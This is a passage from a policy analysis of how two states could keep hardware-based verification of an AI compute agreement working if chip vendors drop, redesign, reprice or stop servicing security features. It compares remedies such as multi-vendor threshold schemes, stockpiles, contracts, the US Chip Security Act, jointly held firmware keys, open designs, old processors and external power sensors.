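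In SVR3, each user protects the backup with a PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so the enclaves allow only a few guesses to keep an attacker from trying them all. SVR3 divides the secret among SGX on Microsoft's cloud, SEV-SNP on Google's and Nitro on Amazon's, and an attacker has to break all three to get it. The designers reason that vendors patch many flaws quickly, so an attacker is unlikely to have a working attack on every design at the same time.

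Signal also had to stop anyone from resetting the guess count to an earlier value, much as the two states have to protect their running total. It keeps the count in the memory of a group of seven servers, which must agree on every change, so restoring an old copy on one server does not reset the count. The group still works if two servers fail. The two states could store their total this way, with some servers in each country, but either state could then halt the program by switching off its own servers.

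According to Connell and colleagues, all this costs only $0.0025 per user per year at Signal's scale, and a recovery takes about a third of a second.

SVR3 protects secrets well, but it works only as long as all three products do. If SGX disappeared before Signal arranged a substitute, users could not rebuild their keys from the other two parts. Signal has time to prepare, because the app on a working phone could create a new set of parts for different enclaves.

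A threshold scheme gives up some secrecy in return for surviving a loss. Suppose the secret is the number 20. Draw a straight line that starts there, such as y = 20 + 7x, and give each enclave one point on it:

- Intel's enclave holds 27, the value at x = 1.
- AMD's holds 34, the value at x = 2.
- Amazon's holds 41, the value at x = 3.

Any two points determine the line. If Intel's product disappears, the user can see from 34 and 41 that the line rises by 7 at each step, and follow it back to 34 − 14 = 20. One point alone fits a line from any starting value, so an attacker who breaks a single enclave learns nothing. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes that last statement exact.)

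The same trade-off applies to quotes. Suppose the inspected state runs the checking program on three vendors' products, and the verifying state accepts an answer that at least *k* of them support. The scheme still works if it loses up to 3 − *k* vendors, and a cheating state has to break *k* products. The last column below assumes that each vendor has a 30% chance of dropping its product during the agreement, independently of the others.

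| Rule | Vendors it can lose | Products a cheat must break | Chance that the scheme loses its evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor only | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| Any one of three | 2 | 1 | 2.7% |
| Any two of three | 1 | 2 | 21.6% |
| All three | 0 | 3 | 65.7% |

Requiring evidence from all three vendors makes the scheme more than twice as likely to lose its evidence as relying on one. Requiring evidence from any two of the three is better for a long agreement, but its advantage over a single vendor is smaller than it might seem. The 30% chance of each vendor withdrawing is only an illustration, and it is doubtful that their decisions are independent, because Intel, AMD and Amazon all serve the same cloud market and may change their plans for the same reasons.

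Splitting trust among several vendors mainly protects against the risk that one will drop, change the price of or stop supporting its product. It also multiplies the review work. If the states needed 40 approved images over ten years for one product, they might need 120 for three products.

The two states would gain less security from this than Signal does. A different company guards each of Signal's three groups of machines, but in the example all the machines would be in the inspected state's building, where the same engineers could attack each of them with similar equipment. Nitro would also not be an obvious third choice, since Amazon offers it as part of its own cloud.

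### Stockpiles and supply contracts

Before a chip maker stops selling a processor, it usually announces a last order date, so customers who need the chip can make one large final purchase. Suppose the inspected state has 1,000 servers with two processors each, and 2% of the processors fail every year. It would need about 400 replacements over ten years. A stock of 460 would very probably be enough, since failures would rarely exceed 400 by that much through chance alone. At $5,000 each, the stock would cost $2.3 million.

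The states would also need motherboards and memory, because later parts may not fit. A repaired server also needs a new certificate from Intel. The states could reduce that problem by storing complete servers that Intel had already certified, then installing the last patch and collecting the last certificates before Intel closed the service.

A stockpile of servers protects against withdrawal, redesign and price rises. It does not protect against flaws found after Intel stops issuing patches, so it is most useful for covering the years before a successor is ready. Storage is also a problem, because either state could tamper with spares kept in its own warehouse, and the verifying state could refuse to release them. Fitting the store with locks from both states and choosing at random which server to use next would address much of this risk.

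A long-term contract could also cover servicing. The states would pay Intel to keep supplying patches, certificates and verification data until a fixed date, and to leave its source code with a third party that would release it if Intel stopped. Intel already sells extended servicing for some processors, though fifteen years would be a long commitment.

Such a contract guards against all four kinds of change on paper, but a court would probably award money for a breach, which is little use to a verifying state that needs an attestation quote. The vendor's business can also change hands. IBM had long made chips for sensitive military systems under an arrangement with the US Defense Department, but in 2015 it transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which had owners in Abu Dhabi, and the department had to make new arrangements. A contract might also be no help if the vendor's government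 forbade it to serve the other state.

### A legal requirement, and the Chip Security Act

A statute can bind every company that wants to sell in a market. The United States is close to passing one on AI chips, the Chip Security Act, but its purpose is to catch smuggling to China. It would require ways to check whether exported chips had gone somewhere unauthorized.

Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill and two other measures to limit China's access to chips would go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In late August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that all three were in the Senate version and that conservative groups were pressing House leaders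 to keep them.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) described Scott's approval as the last one needed and expected the combined defence text within days. As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law.

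The wording could still change. Huizenga (2026) offered one detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the House defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The term is broad enough to include periodic audits at the buyer's site, statements from a reliable company that it still controls the chips, and remote location checks.

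Commerce would have up to two years to assess whether the mechanisms needed strengthening, and up to two more years after the assessment to require stronger ones. If the law took effect at the end of December 2026, a requirement based on the first assessment could come as late as December 2030.

This would do little for the two states. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could meet its obligation with audits, which need no feature in the chip. The text does not authorise Commerce to demand location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It also exempts chips inside the United States, so if the United States were one of the two states, the law would not cover its own data centres. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they burdened American competitiveness too heavily.

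Even the audits might be weak. Rehman (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026) points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to move chips before the auditors came. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the objection follows from the committee's wording.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer requests to confirm his account. If Foster is right, a law could get a feature into chips sooner than the industry's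 public position suggests.

A statute written for verification would have to name the property the states need, apply to domestic chips, and set a minimum servicing period. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a precedent for the servicing period. It generally expects makers to handle security flaws for at least five years, though that would cover only a third of a fifteen-year agreement. A law could also make the feature less credible abroad, since the verifying state might distrust a security circuit that its rival's government had ordered.

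### Who approves the firmware?

Secure boot usually lets only the vendor patch a chip's firmware. At manufacture, the vendor permanently stores a public key, or a hash of it, in the chip, which then runs only firmware signed with the matching private key. If the vendor stops issuing patches, nobody else can supply one that the chip will accept.

The states could ask the vendor to make a batch of chips that accept firmware signed with a different key, held by a verifier they choose. A safer arrangement would require two signatures, one from each state. Neither state could then install firmware that the other had not approved, and together they could keep patching the chips after the vendor stopped supporting them.

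This is one of the few remedies aimed directly at the end of servicing. Besides the key, the states would have to obtain the firmware's source code and enough documentation to change it safely, and pay engineers who understood both. They still could not repair a flaw in the circuits, and the arrangement would not supply new chips if the vendor dropped the product.

Intel would refuse to hand over the key that approves updates for all its ordinary processors, since whoever held it could attack Intel's other customers. The states would need separate keys for their own batch of processors and would have to order that batch before manufacture. They would also need a rule for deadlock, because either state could leave a known flaw unpatched by withholding its signature.

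### Open designs and supervised factories

The states could use a security processor whose design anyone can read, instead of taking over a vendor's firmware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) names three projects that could help: OpenTitan, a design for a small security chip; Caliptra, a security block that chip makers can build into larger processors; and seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers have mathematically proved that its code meets its specification.

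With an open design, a second factory can make the chip if the first stops, and the states can write their own patches and decide when to change the design. Open-design projects have limited resources, but Aarne and Petrie think governments and philanthropists could easily change that.

A published design can still contain a deliberately hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards in ways that outsiders could not easily see. They suggest that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce. Joint design matters most for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because nobody can prove a physical barrier correct with mathematics, as they can with software.

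States that could not work together might use two security processors, one from each side. Both would do the same work, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the cost might rise from 5% of the AI chip's price to 10%. This is a two-of-two rule in the table above. It is hard to cheat, but the device stops working if either side stops supplying its processor.

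The factory could also make something other than the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose round-the-clock oversight of production, testing by a party other than the manufacturer, and detailed imaging of a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine a fraction *p* of the devices and *n* of them are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of finding a single compromised device. Sampling therefore suits agreements that a state could break only by compromising many chips. It offers little protection if one compromised machine can sign false answers for a whole data centre.

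Inspectors also need to compare what they photograph with the published design. Baker and colleagues say that matching a scanned chip to its design files is an open research problem, as is producing thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot and confidential computing.

### Processors older than the motive to tamper

Nuclear disarmament researchers have tried a much simpler way to avoid a suspect chip. An inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real warhead before a state dismantles it, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal how the warhead works. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement privately and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. The state worries that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that it will pass a fake.

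In work published in 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a prototype for warhead inspections around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip's designers had no reason to prepare for such inspections more than forty years later. It also has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough for an expert to examine under a microscope.

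The prototype measured the energies of gamma rays from a radioactive object and compared the pattern with a stored template from a reference object. Kütt and Glaser showed that a 1970s processor can handle both tasks, but they used radioactive test sources and did not test the prototype on warheads.

A 6502 processor could also do part of the two states' work. A total of 10²⁶ operations fits in 11 bytes, and adding another number of that size takes roughly 130 clock cycles. At one million cycles a second, the processor could add more than 7,000 entries a second. But it could not inspect the traffic in an AI cluster, where one fast network link can carry 50 billion bytes a second.

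Such a device needs no patches or certificates from Intel, so Intel's plans would not affect it. But it has no built-in key to prove its identity remotely, so inspectors would have to check it in person, seal it and return to examine the seal.

The supply of old chips is limited, and newly made copies would lack the advantage of age. Someone could also tamper with an old chip today or put an old label on a new one. To guard against this, the states could buy many chips from unrelated sellers, then choose at random which to install and which to cut open and inspect.

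### Sensors outside the chip

The states could also watch the AI chips from outside, with the network taps and power sensors described earlier. Some of these devices can be added to existing machines, so they would keep working even if the chip maker removed security features.

With power sensors, the verifying state measures how much electricity the cluster used and estimates how much computing that electricity could have supported. The inspected state declares its jobs, and a trusted computer reruns parts of them to check the declarations. If the declared jobs account for much less computing than the estimate, the inspected state needs to explain the difference.

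The weakness is the margin of error. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, a state with 100,000 chips might hide 5,000 chips' worth of work. Baker and colleagues expect features inside the chip to eventually leave the smallest margins of error, so the states would give up some precision for independence from the vendor.

The sensors are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues list open problems in estimating a job's power use, detecting data designed to fool a partial repeat, and building tamper-proof enclosures for servers. The states would also need the jointly secured computer clusters mentioned earlier. AI chip redesigns would still cause work, since different power use or faster network links would require new calibration and perhaps new devices.

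### Who would pay for custom hardware?

Purpose-built hardware depends on public budgets and a small group of builders instead of a commercial market. Intel spreads the cost of security work over millions of processors. If a custom chip cost $50 million to design and test, and the states bought 5,000, that would add $10,000 to the cost of each chip, compared with about $2.50 if the same amount were spread over the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted.

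Fewer users also means fewer people looking for flaws. A device used only in a few guarded data centres might have as many flaws as a widely used one, but a much better reputation because fewer of them had been found. Aarne and Petrie's proposal to give security researchers randomly chosen samples would help, provided the states also paid for the research.

Governments lose specialised skills too. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the country's nuclear weapons agency had forgotten how to make Fogbank, a material used in warheads. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. A verification agency with one small team of chip designers could easily lose its expertise in the same way.

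The objection is strong, but depending on a team funded by the two states is less bad than depending on Intel. Intel has never promised the states anything, whereas they can promise each other to fund the team and set the money aside at the start. Forty engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $180 million over fifteen years, which is 0.15% of the $120 billion that Baker and colleagues estimate for replacing four million AI chips. Setting the money aside would also stop a state that regretted the agreement from quietly cutting the team's funding, though that state could still refuse to let the team's devices into its data centres.

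### Time, cost and remaining dependence

The times below are rough estimates from the end of 2026, except for the dates in the US bill. "All four" means the vendor drops the feature, redesigns it, raises its price or stops servicing it.

| Remedy | Changes it guards against | Time to readiness | Cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties in the agreement | Dropped, redesigned | Months | Mostly negotiation | At least one product must qualify |
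| Common evidence format | Easier switching after a withdrawal or redesign | One to three years | Low | Vendors must adopt it |
| Two of three vendors | Any change at one vendor | One to three years | Up to three times the review work | The shared cloud market |
| Stockpile | Dropped, redesigned, priced up | Before the last order date | About $2 million for processors in the example | Intel's patches and certificates |
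| Supply contract | All four, on paper | One to two years | Whatever the vendor charges | The vendor's survival and its government |
| Statute | Dropped, and others if the text covers them | One to four years under the US bill's limits | Falls on vendors and buyers | Future legislatures |
| Firmware keys | Unserviced | The next suitable chip | Low per chip, plus a permanent team | New chips, source code and both signatures |
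| Open security processor | All four | Five years or more inside AI chips | High for a small order | Factories and public funding |
| Old processors | All four | A few years from prototype to approved device | Low per device | A limited stock and regular inspections |
| Outside sensors | Dropped, priced up and unserviced chip features | Several years of research | Unknown | Public funding and a few builders |

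Several of the quicker remedies work best together. A properties clause is nearly useless without a second approved product, and a stockpile gives the states a few years to approve one. The slower remedies are harder to time. If the states began work on outside sensors only after signing in 2028, and the work took five years, the sensors would be ready in 2033. Intel would stop patching Diamond Rapids that same year if it serviced the chip for about as long as the 3rd-generation Xeons.
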